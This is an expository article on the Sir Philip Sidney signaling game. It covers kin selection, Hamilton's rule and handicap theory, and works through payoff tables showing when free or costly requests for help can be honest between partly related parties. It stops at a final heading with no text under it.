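# The Sir Philip Sidney Game: Honest Signaling Between Parties Who Partly Share Interests

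## The game and the ideas behind it

The Sir Philip Sidney game is a mathematical model of a request for help. One player holds a resource. The other may badly need it, and can signal need whether or not the need is real. The holder sees only the signal and must decide whether to give up the resource. The British biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the game in 1991, and it is usually applied to young animals begging from their parents.

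The game is named after a story about Sir Philip Sidney, an Elizabethan poet and statesman who was fatally wounded fighting the Spanish at Zutphen, in the Netherlands, in 1586. Legend has it that he gave his water to a wounded soldier with the words "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine." In Maynard Smith's version, Sidney cannot tell whether the soldier will die without a drink or is merely thirsty and has a decent chance of surviving anyway. He has only the soldier's plea to go on, and a merely thirsty soldier would like the water too. The puzzle is why anyone should believe a request when the person asking would gain by exaggerating.

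Maynard Smith raised a problem that arises before honesty matters in *My explanation of the Sir Philip Sidney game*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1997. Even if the soldier's plea is honest, it is not obvious why natural selection would favor Sidney giving him the water. Maynard Smith addressed this by making the soldier Sidney's brother.

### Why give anything away

A gene can spread by helping its carrier reproduce, or by making its carrier help others who are likely to carry copies of the same gene. Biologists call the second route kin selection when those helped are relatives. *The philosophy of social evolution* (Birch, 2017) recounts that J. B. S. Haldane, then Maynard Smith's supervisor, supposedly announced in a London pub that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Maynard Smith vouched for the story, but others have disputed it. The numbers come from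 the chance that a relative shares a rare gene by descent, which is one in two for a brother and one in eight for a first cousin.

Haldane published a fuller version in 1955. Suppose a rare gene makes its carriers jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of dying. If the child is the rescuer's own or a sibling, the rescues save five copies of the gene for every copy lost. For a grandchild or nephew, the ratio falls to two and a half to one, and for a first cousin the advantage is very slight.

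In 1964 W. D. Hamilton turned this into a general condition, now called Hamilton's rule. Selection favors a helpful act when

rB > C,

where C is what the act costs the helper in expected offspring, B is what it gains the recipient, and r is the relatedness between them. (The capitals are there because small b and c have other jobs in the Sidney game.) For the drowning sibling the rule gives 0.5 × 1 > 0.1, so jumping in pays. Relatedness here means more than a shared family tree. As Rubin explains in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024), it measures how much likelier a carrier of the gene is than a non-carrier to have a carrier as its partner. If everyone in the population already has the gene, helping a brother does nothing special for it.

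Hamilton also supplied the bookkeeping, under the name inclusive fitness. His definition starts from an individual's own reproductive success and strips out whatever it owes to the behavior of others. It then adds the effects the individual has on others, each weighted by relatedness. Work on the Sidney game mostly uses a simpler sum:

inclusive fitness = own payoff + k × the other player's payoff,

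with k standing for relatedness. The two definitions are not the same, and the difference matters for some questions, as the last part of this section explains.

### Why believe a request

Relatedness gives Sidney a reason to help a dying brother, but it doesn't explain how he can tell whether his brother is dying or only thirsty. The best-known answer when Maynard Smith wrote was the handicap principle of the biologist Amotz Zahavi, who argued in 1975 that signals are reliable because they burden the signaler. Zahavi was thinking of the extravagant ornaments of male animals. A male who can carry such an ornament and survive must be in good condition, and the burden would be too great for a feeble male who tried to fake it.

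Many biologists doubted that this could work. One of Maynard Smith's objections in 1976 was that a female who chose a handicapped mate would have handicapped sons. Grafen (1990) defended the idea formally in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*. In his model, each male has a quality that females cannot see and chooses how much to advertise, and females infer quality from the advertising. Grafen proved that if such a system is stable, with better males advertising more and males who are judged better getting more matings, then females judge quality correctly, and advertising itself harms males and harms worse males more.

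His reasoning is roughly as follows. Females would ignore uninformative advertising, so advertising in a stable system must be informative. No male can gain by advertising slightly more than he does, so the extra advertising must harm him at least as much as the better reputation would help him. Better males do advertise more, so the extra advertising must harm them less relative to the benefit it brings.

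Maynard Smith's game is a much simpler version of the same idea, with two levels of need and one signal, and he was pleased that nobody needed hard calculus to follow it. Unlike in the ornament story, the signal costs needy and healthy signalers the same, but needy ones stand to gain more from the resource. Grafen's condition concerns cost relative to gain, so it covers both cases.

### The moves and the payoffs

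The game has two players, a donor who holds a single indivisible resource and a signaler who knows its own need and may ask for the resource. The version below follows *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 1997), whose notation has become common in later work.

1. Chance settles the signaler's state. It is needy with probability m and healthy with probability 1 − m. The signaler learns its state. The donor knows only the odds.
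2. The signaler either sends a signal, at a cost c, or stays silent, which is free.
3. The donor sees the signal or the silence, and then gives the resource or keeps it.

Payoffs are fitnesses, most easily read as chances of survival. Whoever consumes the resource gets 1, minus any fitness lost by signaling. A signaler who goes without loses *a* if needy and *b* if healthy, where *a* is greater than *b*. A donor who gives the resource away loses *d*.

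| Signaler's state | Signaler's move | Donor's move | Signaler's payoff | Donor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needy | Silent | Keeps | 1 − a | 1 |
| Needy | Signals | Keeps | 1 − a − c | 1 |
| Healthy | Silent | Keeps | 1 − b | 1 |
| Healthy | Signals | Keeps | 1 − b − c | 1 |
| Either | Silent | Gives | 1 | 1 − d |
| Either | Signals | Gives | 1 − c | 1 − d |

The signaler incurs the cost c whether or not the donor responds. Bergstrom and Lachmann exclude signals whose cost falls once the donor gives in, because a signaler could use them to blackmail the donor by harming itself until help arrives.

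A strategy is a complete plan, fixed before the player knows what situation it will face. Each player has two situations to plan for and two possible moves in each, which makes four strategies apiece. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, list them all:

| Signaler | Donor |
|---|---|
| Signal only if needy | Give only if there is a signal |
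| Signal only if healthy | Give only if there is no signal |
| Always signal | Always give |
| Never signal | Never give |

Some analyses drop the second row. Bergstrom and Lachmann discard "signal only if healthy" because it separates the two states just as "signal only if needy" does, and they discard "give only if there is no signal" because, they argue, it is never the best choice. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) report in *Maynard Smith revisited* that Simon Huttegger and Kevin Zollman consider the second omission a mistake. When signals are free, the reversed code works as well as the usual one, since silence can mean "I am in need" as well as a cry can. When signals are costly, the two codes are no longer interchangeable, because they differ in whether needy or healthy signalers bear the cost.

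Maynard Smith's own letters were different. Going by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's restatement of the 1991 game, they translate like this:

| Meaning | Letter here | Maynard Smith's version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the signaler is needy | m | p |
| Loss to a needy signaler without the resource | a | 1 |
| Loss to a healthy signaler without the resource | b | 1 − V |
| Loss to a donor who gives | d | 1 − U |
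| Relatedness | k | r |

In Maynard Smith's version, V is the survival chance of a signaler who is not thirsty and gets no water, and U is the survival chance of a donor who gives the water away. A thirsty player dies without water, so a equals 1. Signaling multiplies the signaler's survival chance by 1 − c, whereas Bergstrom and Lachmann subtract c. Subtraction would give a player who is already certain to die a negative chance of survival. Bergstrom and Lachmann cite a communication in which Maynard Smith says the two methods give similar results.

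### A worked example

The examples throughout use a = 0.8, b = 0.3, d = 0.4 and m = 0.5. Without the resource, a needy signaler survives with probability 0.2 and a healthy one with probability 0.7. A donor who gives survives with probability 0.6. The signaler is equally likely to be needy or healthy. In Maynard Smith's notation, these values correspond to V = 0.7, U = 0.6 and p = 0.5, except that his needy player has no chance of surviving without the resource, rather than a 0.2 chance. The relatedness k and the signal cost c can vary.

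Take k = 0.6 and a free signal, and suppose a needy signaler asks and the donor gives. The signaler's own payoff is 1 and the donor's is 0.6. The signaler's inclusive fitness is therefore

1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.36.

The donor's is 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.20. The same sum for the other cases gives:

| Signaler's state | Whose inclusive fitness | Donor gives | Donor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needy | Signaler | 1.36 | 0.80 |
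| Needy | Donor | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Healthy | Signaler | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Healthy | Donor | 1.20 | 1.42 |

When the signaler is needy, both players do better if the resource changes hands. When it is healthy, the signaler still does slightly better with the resource (1.36 against 1.30), while the donor does a good deal worse by giving it up (1.20 against 1.42). This is partial common interest: the players agree about one state and disagree about the other. The temptation to exaggerate is small here, only 0.06, but it is there. (Full siblings, at k = 0.5, would have made an awkward illustration, because with these numbers the donor is then exactly indifferent about helping a needy signaler.)

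### What counts as a stable outcome

Honesty is usually said to last if it is part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by switching while the other's strategy stays the same. The players don't need to reason. Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, points to a passage in John Nash's 1949 thesis where the participants only accumulate experience, and the average behavior of whole populations settles into equilibrium.

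An honest signaler signals only when needy, and a trusting donor gives only in response to a signal. At k = 0.6 with a free signal, the signaler gets 1.36 when needy and 1.30 when not, each half the time, for an average of 1.33. The donor averages 1.31. This pair is not an equilibrium, because the signaler can raise its average to 1.36 by always signaling. The donor then learns nothing from the signal and averages 1.20 if it continues to give, but would average 1.27 if it always kept the resource.

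Silence and refusal, by contrast, are stable together. If the donor never gives, the signaler gains nothing by asking, and if the signaler never asks, the donor does best to keep the resource. But the signaler then averages only 1.05 and the donor 1.27, so both do worse than under honesty. The signaler's incentive to exaggerate therefore hurts the signaler too, once the donor ignores its requests. Honesty can hold if k is high enough to remove that incentive, or if the signal's cost is high enough to outweigh it.

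Biologists often use a stricter test, which Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no small minority playing something else can invade once everyone has adopted it. Huttegger and Zollman state it for a game between two players in identical roles. Write u(s, t) for the payoff of strategy s against strategy t. Then s* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy s,

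- u(s*, s*) ≥ u(s, s*), and
- whenever those two are equal, u(s*, s) > u(s, s).

The first condition is Nash's. The second requires that newcomers who do equally well against the established strategy do worse once they start meeting each other. The Sidney game fits this form if each individual's strategy specifies what to do both when asking and when holding the resource.

An outcome can be a Nash equilibrium and still fail the stricter test. Suppose signalers never signal and donors never give. A mutant donor who would respond to a signal never receives one, so it does exactly as well as the other donors, and selection doesn't stop such mutants from spreading by drift. Sigmund remarks that Maynard Smith himself continued to confuse the two ideas, and much of the literature on this game, including Bergstrom and Lachmann's work, uses Nash equilibria. Neither test shows how likely a population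 is to reach a given outcome, a gap that Kane and Zollman count among the main weaknesses of handicap models.

### A stake in the other's survival

The payoffs do not require the players to be kin. Bergstrom and Lachmann thank Maynard Smith for pointing out that the model applies to any two individuals with an interest in one another's survival. Their example is a mated pair, whose members are usually unrelated.

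On this reading, k is the weight a player gives to the other's payoff. At k = 0, the donor gives no weight to the other's fate, so it never gives and there is no reason to signal. At k = 1, each player counts the other's payoff as fully as its own, so their inclusive fitnesses are identical and no conflict can arise. The interesting cases are in between, where the players share only some of their interests. The game gives both players the same k, which is natural for full siblings but harder to justify without kinship, because one partner may well depend on the other more than the other depends on it.

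### Limits of the method

Adding up weighted payoffs is convenient, but Bergstrom and Lachmann acknowledge its limitations. The method assumes that fitness effects are additive, meaning that the effect of one player's behavior does not depend on what the other does. If two helpers who meet achieve more together than the sum of their separate contributions, the method misses the surplus. It also treats relatedness, k, as a fixed input, whereas in a full genetic model relatedness is part of the population's structure and can shift as the population evolves. Finally, the stability results are local, so they apply to a population in which nearly everyone already plays the equilibrium and do not establish what happens far from it.

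A further objection, raised by Rubin, is that "own payoff plus k times the relative's payoff" is not inclusive fitness as Hamilton defined it, because it doesn't remove the effects of others. If two relatives both carry a trait and someone adds up the trait's success this way, they count each relative's payoff twice, once in its own total and once, multiplied by k, in its partner's.

The error cancels for a single decision. When the donor in the example gives to a needy signaler, its own payoff falls by 0.4 and the signaler's rises by 0.8, so the net change is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08. This is Hamilton's rule, and it matches the difference between 1.20 and 1.12 in the table. The error becomes a problem in whole populations, where a mutant's relatives are more likely than average to be mutants too, so we can no longer change one player's behavior while holding the other's fixed. Rubin concludes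 that the shortcut sometimes finds the right equilibria, sometimes gives conditions that are necessary but not sufficient, and can be badly wrong about how likely each outcome is to evolve. Bruner and Rubin use the Sidney game to argue against the shortcut in *Inclusive Fitness and the Problem of Honest Communication* (2020).

The shortcut is defensible in some cases. Rubin notes that double counting nearly disappears for genes that are rarely expressed, since a helper's partner will then almost never be showing the same behavior. When k stands for a stake other than kinship, the weighted sum describes what each player has to gain or lose, and there are no genes to count twice. For evolution among relatives, the conditions under which no single player gains by switching strategies are more reliable than estimates of how often honesty will evolve.

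## When a free request is honest

When a request is free (*c* = 0), whether the donor can trust it depends only on what the two players want in each state. A transfer lowers the donor's payoff by *d* and raises the signaler's by *a* or *b*, depending on the signaler's state. Each player weights the other's change in payoff by *k*.

| Signaler's state | Donor's net gain from giving | Donor wants to give if | Signaler's net gain from receiving | Signaler wants to receive if |
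|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needy | ka − d | k ≥ d/a | a − kd | k ≤ a/d |
| Healthy | kb − d | k ≥ d/b | b − kd | k ≤ b/d |

For a free request to be honest and useful, the donor must want to give to a needy signaler (k ≥ d/a) and to refuse a healthy one (k ≤ d/b). A healthy signaler must also prefer to go without (k ≥ b/d), which keeps the request honest. It would still benefit from the water, but it does not ask because its brother's loss, even discounted by k, would outweigh its own gain.

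A needy signaler has to want the resource as well, but that never fails when the donor is willing. The donor discounts the signaler's gain and counts its own loss in full, while the signaler does the opposite, so the signaler welcomes any transfer the donor would choose to make. The upper limit, d/b, also takes care of itself. If k is at least b/d and no more than 1, then *b* can't be larger than *d*, and d/b is at least 1. So the whole condition comes down to this:

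k ≥ d/a and k ≥ b/d.

Bergstrom and Lachmann give the conditions for a signal of any cost c to be honest: a > c + kd > b and a > d/k > b. Setting c to zero gives the same result, except that their strict inequalities rule out ties.

### The range of disagreement

For a fixed k, the two players can disagree about how great the signaler's need must be before the resource should change hands. The signaler's need, x, is what it loses by going without the resource. The signaler wants the resource whenever x is above kd, but the donor wants to hand it over only when x is above d/k, which is a higher threshold for any k below 1. When x is between kd and d/k, the signaler wants the resource and the donor wants to keep it.

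A free request is honest when the healthy signaler's loss is below the range of disagreement and the needy signaler's loss is above it. With d = 0.4, that range runs from 0.2 to 0.8 at k = 0.5, narrows to 0.32 to 0.5 at k = 0.8, and shrinks to the single point 0.4 at k = 1.

The two states therefore have to differ enough in need. Since *a* must be at least *d*/*k* and *b* at most *kd*, the ratio *a*/*b* must be at least 1/*k*², whatever the value of *d*. For full siblings, a needy signaler must stand to lose at least four times as much as a healthy one. For first cousins, the factor is 64. A free request between distant relatives can be honest in principle, but only when it distinguishes a desperate need from a trivial one.

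### The worked example

With a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and d = 0.4, the donor wants to give to a needy signaler when relatedness is above 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A healthy signaler stops wanting the resource when relatedness reaches 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The donor would want to give to a healthy signaler only above 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, which is impossible because relatedness cannot exceed 1. The possible values of relatedness therefore fall into three zones, divided at 0.5 and 0.75.

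| Relatedness | Donor wants to give to | Healthy signaler wants the resource | A free request is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Nobody | Yes | Ignored |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | The needy only | Yes | Unreliable |
| 0.75 and above | The needy only | No | Honest |

Huttegger and Zollman describe the same progression in words in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*. If parent and young are only slightly related, the parent always keeps the resource. If they are more closely related, the parent wants to feed needy young but not healthy ones, while both kinds of young want to be fed. If they are more closely related still, the young want food only when the parent wants to give it.

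The earlier calculation at k = 0.6 fell in the middle zone, where a healthy signaler gained 0.06 by lying. At k = 0.8 the inclusive fitnesses are as follows:

| Signaler's state | Whose inclusive fitness | Donor gives | Donor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needy | Signaler | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| Needy | Donor | 1.40 | 1.16 |
| Healthy | Signaler | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| Healthy | Donor | 1.40 | 1.56 |

Both players now prefer a transfer when the signaler is needy and no transfer when it is healthy. An honest signaler facing a trusting donor averages 1.49, and would get 1.48 by always asking or 1.25 by never asking. The donor averages 1.48, and would get 1.40 by always giving or 1.36 by never giving. Neither gains by switching, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium even though asking is free. But a healthy signaler does only 0.02 better by not asking, because k = 0.8 is barely past the threshold.

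*Honesty through repeated interactions* (Rich and Zollman, 2015) maps the game by relatedness and signal cost. Where *kd* exceeds *b*, a region the paper calls pure common interest, completely honest communication is possible without any signal cost. At lower relatedness, the healthy signaler is tempted to signal need, and honesty in a single encounter requires a signal that costs at least *b* − *kd*.

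Honesty isn't the only stable outcome in the free zone. If signalers never ask, the donor must act on the odds alone, and by Bergstrom and Lachmann's condition it gives whenever d < k(ma + (1 − m)b). In the example, that means k above 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73. At k = 0.8 the uninformed donor gives every time and averages 1.40, while the signaler averages 1.48. Both would do better under honesty, the donor by 0.08 and the signaler by 0.01, but neither can bring it about alone. A signaler who starts asking honestly changes nothing if the donor gives anyway, and a donor who starts waiting for requests leaves a silent needy brother without water. Huttegger and Zollman find that even clones, with k = 1, can end up without informative signals, especially when need is very common or very rare.

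The middle zone also depends on how much the donor loses by giving. If d rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the other numbers stay the same, the donor's threshold rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, because giving now does the donor more harm. The healthy signaler's threshold falls to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for the same reason, since the signaler has a stake in the donor's survival. At any k high enough for the donor to help, a healthy signaler no longer wants the resource, so the donor can believe a request. This happens whenever d² is at least ab.

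### When more shared interest makes signals useless

If d returns to 0.4 and the healthy signaler's loss rises from 0.3 to 0.5, a healthy signaler who goes without the resource survives with probability 0.5 rather than 0.7. The donor's threshold for helping the needy is still 0.5, but its threshold for giving to a healthy signaler drops to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The healthy signaler would stop wanting the resource only at k = 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, so it always wants it.

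| Relatedness | Donor wants to give to | Healthy signaler wants the resource | A free request is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Nobody | Yes | Ignored |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | The needy only | Yes | Unreliable |
| Above 0.8 | Everyone | Yes | Pointless |

When k = 0.9 and the signaler is healthy, the donor gets 1.50 by giving the resource and 1.45 by keeping it, while the signaler gets 1.54 with the resource and 1.40 without it. If the signaler is needy, both prefer the transfer by a wider margin. Because both players prefer the transfer in either case, the donor gives the resource regardless of the signal, so it has no use for one.

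Which of the two patterns applies depends on whether *b*, the healthy signaler's loss from going without, is smaller or larger than *d*, the donor's loss from giving. At *k* = 1 both players want the larger total payoff. If *b* < *d*, the total is higher when the donor keeps the resource from a healthy signaler, so the right move depends on the signaler's state and information about it is valuable. If *b* > *d*, the total is higher when the donor always gives. Between close relatives, free requests can be honest only if the resource is worth more to the donor than to a healthy signaler, but less to the donor than to a needy one.

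The donor and a healthy signaler are in conflict only when the signaler wants the resource (kd < b) and the donor wants to refuse (k < d/b). Rich and Zollman identify conflict with the first condition alone, but with b = 0.5 that condition holds at every k, including k = 0.9, where the two do not disagree. Kane and Zollman state the second condition separately before they introduce the conflict, and Rich and Zollman's later calculations also rely on it.

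Higher relatedness can even reduce how much the donor gains from knowing the signaler's state. At k = 0.7, still with b = 0.5, a donor who doesn't know the state does best by always giving, which averages 1.30. A donor who knew the state would average 1.325, because it could refuse the healthy half of signalers. That advantage of 0.025 shrinks as k rises and disappears at 0.8. So in this example, an honest signal benefits the donor only at values of k where free signals can't be honest.

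Animals sometimes give without a request. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi connect this outcome of the game with what biologists call proactive prosociality, and mention primates that care for another mother's young. The game allows two explanations for such behavior. The donor may want to give in every state, as at k = 0.9 here, or it may prefer to refuse healthy signalers but give to everyone because it can't tell which are healthy and does better than by giving to no one. A reliable signal would change what the donor does only in the second case, so an unprompted gift doesn't by itself show that the parties have nothing to communicate.

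### When one side cares more than the other

The single letter k hides the fact that two separate attitudes are at work. Write k_D for the weight the donor gives to the signaler's payoff, and k_S for the weight the signaler gives to the donor's. The conditions then come apart:

- the donor helps the needy if k_D ≥ d/a and refuses the healthy if k_D ≤ d/b;
- a healthy signaler refrains from asking if k_S ≥ b/d.

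A free request is honest only if the donor cares enough about the signaler to make giving worthwhile and the signaler cares enough about the donor to make honesty worthwhile. More regard from one player can't make up for too little from the other. In the original example, with b = 0.3, the donor needs a weight of at least 0.5 and the signaler a weight of at least 0.75. The table shows what happens with free signals at various pairs of weights, assuming that when requests are uninformative, the donor makes its best choice from the odds of need alone. The last two columns give each player's own average chance of survival, with no weight on the other's.

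| k_D | k_S | Outcome | Signaler survives | Donor survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Honest requests, which the donor grants | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | Unreliable requests; the donor gives to everyone | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | Unreliable requests; the donor gives to everyone | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0 | Unreliable requests; the donor gives to no one | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | The donor gives to no one, whatever it hears | 0.45 | 1.00 |

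The first two rows contain the same two weights, 0.6 and 0.8, but when they are swapped, a free request is no longer honest. With the donor at 0.8 and the signaler at 0.6, the donor is more generous than it needs to be, but the signaler is a little too self-interested to be trusted.

When only the donor cares about the other's survival, the result depends on how much it cares. A donor with k_D = 1 gives to everyone, so the indifferent signaler always gets what it wants. A donor with k_D = 0.6 would help a needy signaler, but it can't tell which signalers are needy, and giving to all of them would reduce its own survival too much. So it gives nothing, and the signaler's survival probability drops to 0.45. If the signaler could commit to asking only when needy, that probability would be 0.85, so its indifference to the donor lowers its own survival.

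Honest requests are useless when only the signaler cares about the other party. A signaler with k_S = 1 would ask only when needy, because taking the resource while healthy would raise its own payoff by 0.3 and lower the donor's by 0.4. But a donor with k_D = 0 has no reason to act on what it learns.

Unequal weights are probably common outside the family. *Attention-Seeking Displays* gives the example of group members, who may benefit from each other's survival. These benefits need not be equal.

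Other models already treat the two sides separately. *Cooperating to show that you care* models costly helping as an honest signal of how much one individual depends on another, and gives the sender a stake V_s and the receiver a stake V_r. As in the Sidney game, each party's choice depends on its own stake, with V_s affecting whether the sender repays the receiver's trust and V_r affecting whether the receiver offers it.

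In *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, Noble (1999) describes a conflict of interest as a case where communication raises the fitness of either the signaler or the receiver and lowers the other's. For instance, an animal that calls others to a limited supply of food loses some of it to them. Noble's models suggest that signaling evolves only when it benefits both parties. Noble adds that kin selection has "no mystical effect" here, because it works by shifting the payoffs until communication benefits both sides. The weights k_D and k_S work the same way, and a high weight for one player does not improve the other's incentives.

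### How the free range fell out of the model

Maynard Smith designed the game to illustrate costly signals. In the Web of Stories interview, he recalled that the result that free signals can also be honest "sort of fell out of the model". He thought it was fairly obvious, but it hadn't occurred to him until he did the algebra. In his notation, the donor helps a thirsty signaler if r ≥ 1 − U, and a signaler who isn't thirsty declines the water if r ≥ (1 − V)/(1 − U). With V = 0.7 and U = 0.6, these thresholds are 0.4 and 0.75. The first is lower than the 0.5 found above because *a* is 1 in his version, but free requests become honest at r = 0.75 in both versions.

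Maynard Smith explained the result by saying that whenever Sidney benefits from giving the water, the soldier benefits from signaling, and that if the soldier doesn't benefit from signaling, Sidney doesn't benefit from giving. Taken literally, these two statements are equivalent, and they also hold in the conflict zone, since a signaler always welcomes what a willing donor would give. The honesty of a free request depends on the converse, that the soldier wants the water only when Sidney would want him to have it. Maynard Smith's summary, that Sidney and the soldier have no conflict of interest, does cover both directions.

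Maynard Smith believed that such situations were everywhere in animal and human behavior. In *An example of a cost-free signal in Drosophila subobscura*, he drew on his early work with fruit flies. Females of this species mate only once, and a male can't force a mated female to mate again. When a male starts courting her, she bends her abdomen toward him and pushes out her egg-laying organ, and he stops at once. The gesture takes her almost no effort and spares her from harassment while she feeds. The male has no reason to ignore it, because courting her further wouldn't lead to mating.

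In the Sidney game, the donor always gives something up and so needs a stake in the signaler's welfare. The male fly loses nothing by leaving and saves time, so he and the female can both prefer that he leave, even if neither has a stake in the other's welfare. The gesture is honest only if unmated females want courtship. If they also wanted to be left alone, they could use the same gesture, and males would do worse by believing it.

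Signals of this kind may be easy for observers to miss. The biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins predicted in 1984 that when signaler and receiver share interests, selection will favor the least costly signals that can still be detected, which they called "conspiratorial whispers". Noble tested this in evolutionary simulations where signals could vary continuously in strength, and found that signals became less costly as the parties' interests came into clearer agreement. In his simpler model, signalers who communicated at all used only the two least costly signals, which are enough to tell two states apart.

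Maynard Smith returned to the problem in *Must Reliable Signals Always Be Costly?* (1994). He concluded that signals can be free, reliable and evolutionarily stable, but that honest signals must be costly if costs and benefits vary uniformly over the whole range. The range of disagreement may explain this. Two states of need can lie on opposite sides of it, as 0.3 and 0.8 do when k = 0.8. But if needs of every size occur, some signalers will fall inside it for any k below 1, and they will want to appear needier than they are.

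## What honesty costs when interests diverge

Between k = 0.5 and k = 0.75 in the running example, the donor can't trust a request if asking doesn't lower the signaler's chance of survival. If asking lowers that chance enough to deter a healthy signaler, but not so much that a needy one no longer benefits from asking, only the needy will ask and the donor can believe them.

### The cheapest believable signal

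Suppose the donor gives whenever it sees a signal and otherwise keeps the resource. A signaler who asks then has an inclusive fitness of 1 − c + k(1 − d), whatever its state. A needy signaler who stays silent gets 1 − a + k, and a healthy one gets 1 − b + k. The needy signaler is willing to ask if a ≥ c + kd, and the healthy one is willing to stay silent if c + kd ≥ b. Together these give

a ≥ c + kd ≥ b.

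The middle term is the total cost of a request to the signaler, which is the signal's own cost plus the donor's loss discounted by k. Honesty requires this total to fall between the two levels of need.

The donor's thresholds for giving don't depend on c. By the time the donor decides, the signaler has already lost c and can't recover it, so c drops out of the donor's comparison. In the running example, no signal can induce a donor with k below 0.5 to help, however large c is.

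The cheapest signal that a donor can believe is therefore

c = b − kd.

At k = 0.6 this is 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.06, which is what a healthy signaler gained by lying when requests were free. At 0.06 the healthy signaler is indifferent, so a signal has to cost slightly more to make honesty strictly better. A needy signaler still gains by requesting at any cost below a − kd, or 0.56, so any cost between 0.06 and 0.56 keeps requests honest. Nothing in the game pushes the cost toward the lower end. Bergstrom and Lachmann use the lowest-cost signal in their comparisons because it is the most favorable case for costly honesty.

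The formula can also be read as the distance between the healthy signaler's loss and the bottom of the range of disagreement, which runs from kd to d/k. At k = 0.6, the range runs from 0.24 to 0.67 and the loss is 0.3, so a believable signal must cost at least 0.06. As relatedness rises, the bottom of the range moves up toward 0.3, and this minimum cost falls from 0.10 at k = 0.5 to zero at k = 0.75.

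If the two players care about each other to different degrees, the smallest signal cost that keeps requests honest is b − k_S d, where k_S is the weight the signaler gives to the donor's payoff. A costly signal can make up for a signaler's indifference to the donor. Suppose the signaler is indifferent (k_S = 0) and the donor gives the signaler's payoff a weight of k_D = 0.6. When requests are cost-free, the donor can't rely on them, and the signaler survives with probability 0.45. A signal cost of 0.3 makes requests believable and raises that probability to 0.70.

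### Rare liars cost as much as common ones

The quantity b − kd does not depend on m, the probability of need. A healthy signaler already knows that it is healthy, so the odds of being healthy don't affect its decision whether to lie. Even if only one signaler in a thousand is healthy, the signal's cost must be high enough to deter that one from lying, and the 999 needy signalers bear that cost when they signal.

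The value of the information does depend on m. A signal is useful only when it changes what the donor does, and if nearly everyone is needy, it rarely does. So as healthy signalers become rarer, the benefit of identifying them shrinks while the cost of each request stays the same.

To judge whether the price is worth paying, Bergstrom and Lachmann ask what would happen with no signals at all. The donor then has only the odds to go on. As before, it gives if its average gain from giving is positive, that is, if

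d < k(ma + (1 − m)b).

Without signals, the outcome is *always give* if this inequality holds and *never give* if it is reversed. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium and exists alongside the honest one.

Compared with never giving, honest signaling changes the outcome only when the signaler is needy, in which case it bears the signal cost c and receives the resource. The signaler gains at any cost it would accept. The donor gains only if c is below a − d/k, because it gives weight k to the signaler's cost. At k = 0.6, that limit is 0.13, while needy signalers keep asking until c reaches 0.56. Between those values, honesty is stable, but the donor would be better off if signalers never asked.

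Even the least harmful signal can hurt the donor more than helping benefits it. At k = 0.52, the donor gains 0.016 by helping a needy signaler. The signal lowers the signaler's fitness by 0.092, which the donor counts as a loss of 0.048, three times its gain from helping.

Compared with always giving, honest signaling means that healthy signalers no longer get the resource and needy ones lose c by signaling for it. When interests conflict, both changes hurt the signaler. The donor gains d − kb each time it withholds the resource from a healthy signaler, and loses kc each time a needy one signals.

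In the running example, with needy and healthy signalers equally common, the zone of conflict divides as follows:

| Relatedness | Without signals, the donor | Better off with the cheapest honest signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.55 | Never gives | The signaler only |
| 0.55 to 0.73 | Never gives | Both |
| 0.73 to 0.75 | Always gives | The donor only |

At k = 0.6, when five signalers in ten are needy and the signal costs 0.06, both parties do better with honest signals than without them. The signaler averages 1.30 rather than 1.05, and the donor 1.292 rather than 1.27. If nine signalers in ten are needy and the signal cost is unchanged, the uninformed donor switches to always giving, and both parties do worse with honest signals. The signaler then averages 1.30 rather than 1.36, and the donor 1.19 rather than 1.20.

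### A case where both players lose

The losses can be much larger. When k = 0.5, a = 0.8, b = 0.35, d = 0.2 and m = 0.8, the donor gives up little by handing over the resource, and four signalers in five are needy. The lowest cost that makes a signal believable is b − kd = 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25. Honesty is stable at that cost because d/k = 0.4 lies between b and a.

| | Honest signals at c = 0.25 | No signals, always give |
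|---|---|---|
| Signaler's inclusive fitness | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| Donor's inclusive fitness | 1.205 | 1.30 |
| Signaler's own survival | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Donor's own survival | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Honest signals let the donor withhold the resource from the fifth of signalers that are healthy, which raises the donor's survival by 0.04, but signaling lowers the signalers' survival by 0.27. Knowing the signaler's state raises the donor's inclusive fitness by 0.005, while the donor's share of the signalers' loss lowers it by 0.10.

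The signal costs 0.25 at every value of m, but whether it is worth having changes a good deal:

| Share of signalers who are needy | Without signals, the donor | Signaler: honest / no signals | Donor: honest / no signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Never gives | 1.150 / 1.128 | 1.318 / 1.314 |
| 0.15 | Always gives | 1.150 / 1.400 | 1.303 / 1.300 |
| 0.80 | Always gives | 1.150 / 1.400 | 1.205 / 1.300 |

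With these payoffs, both players gain from costly honest signaling only if fewer than one signaler in nine is needy. If more than one in six is needy, both players lose from it.

### Why the worse outcome is stable

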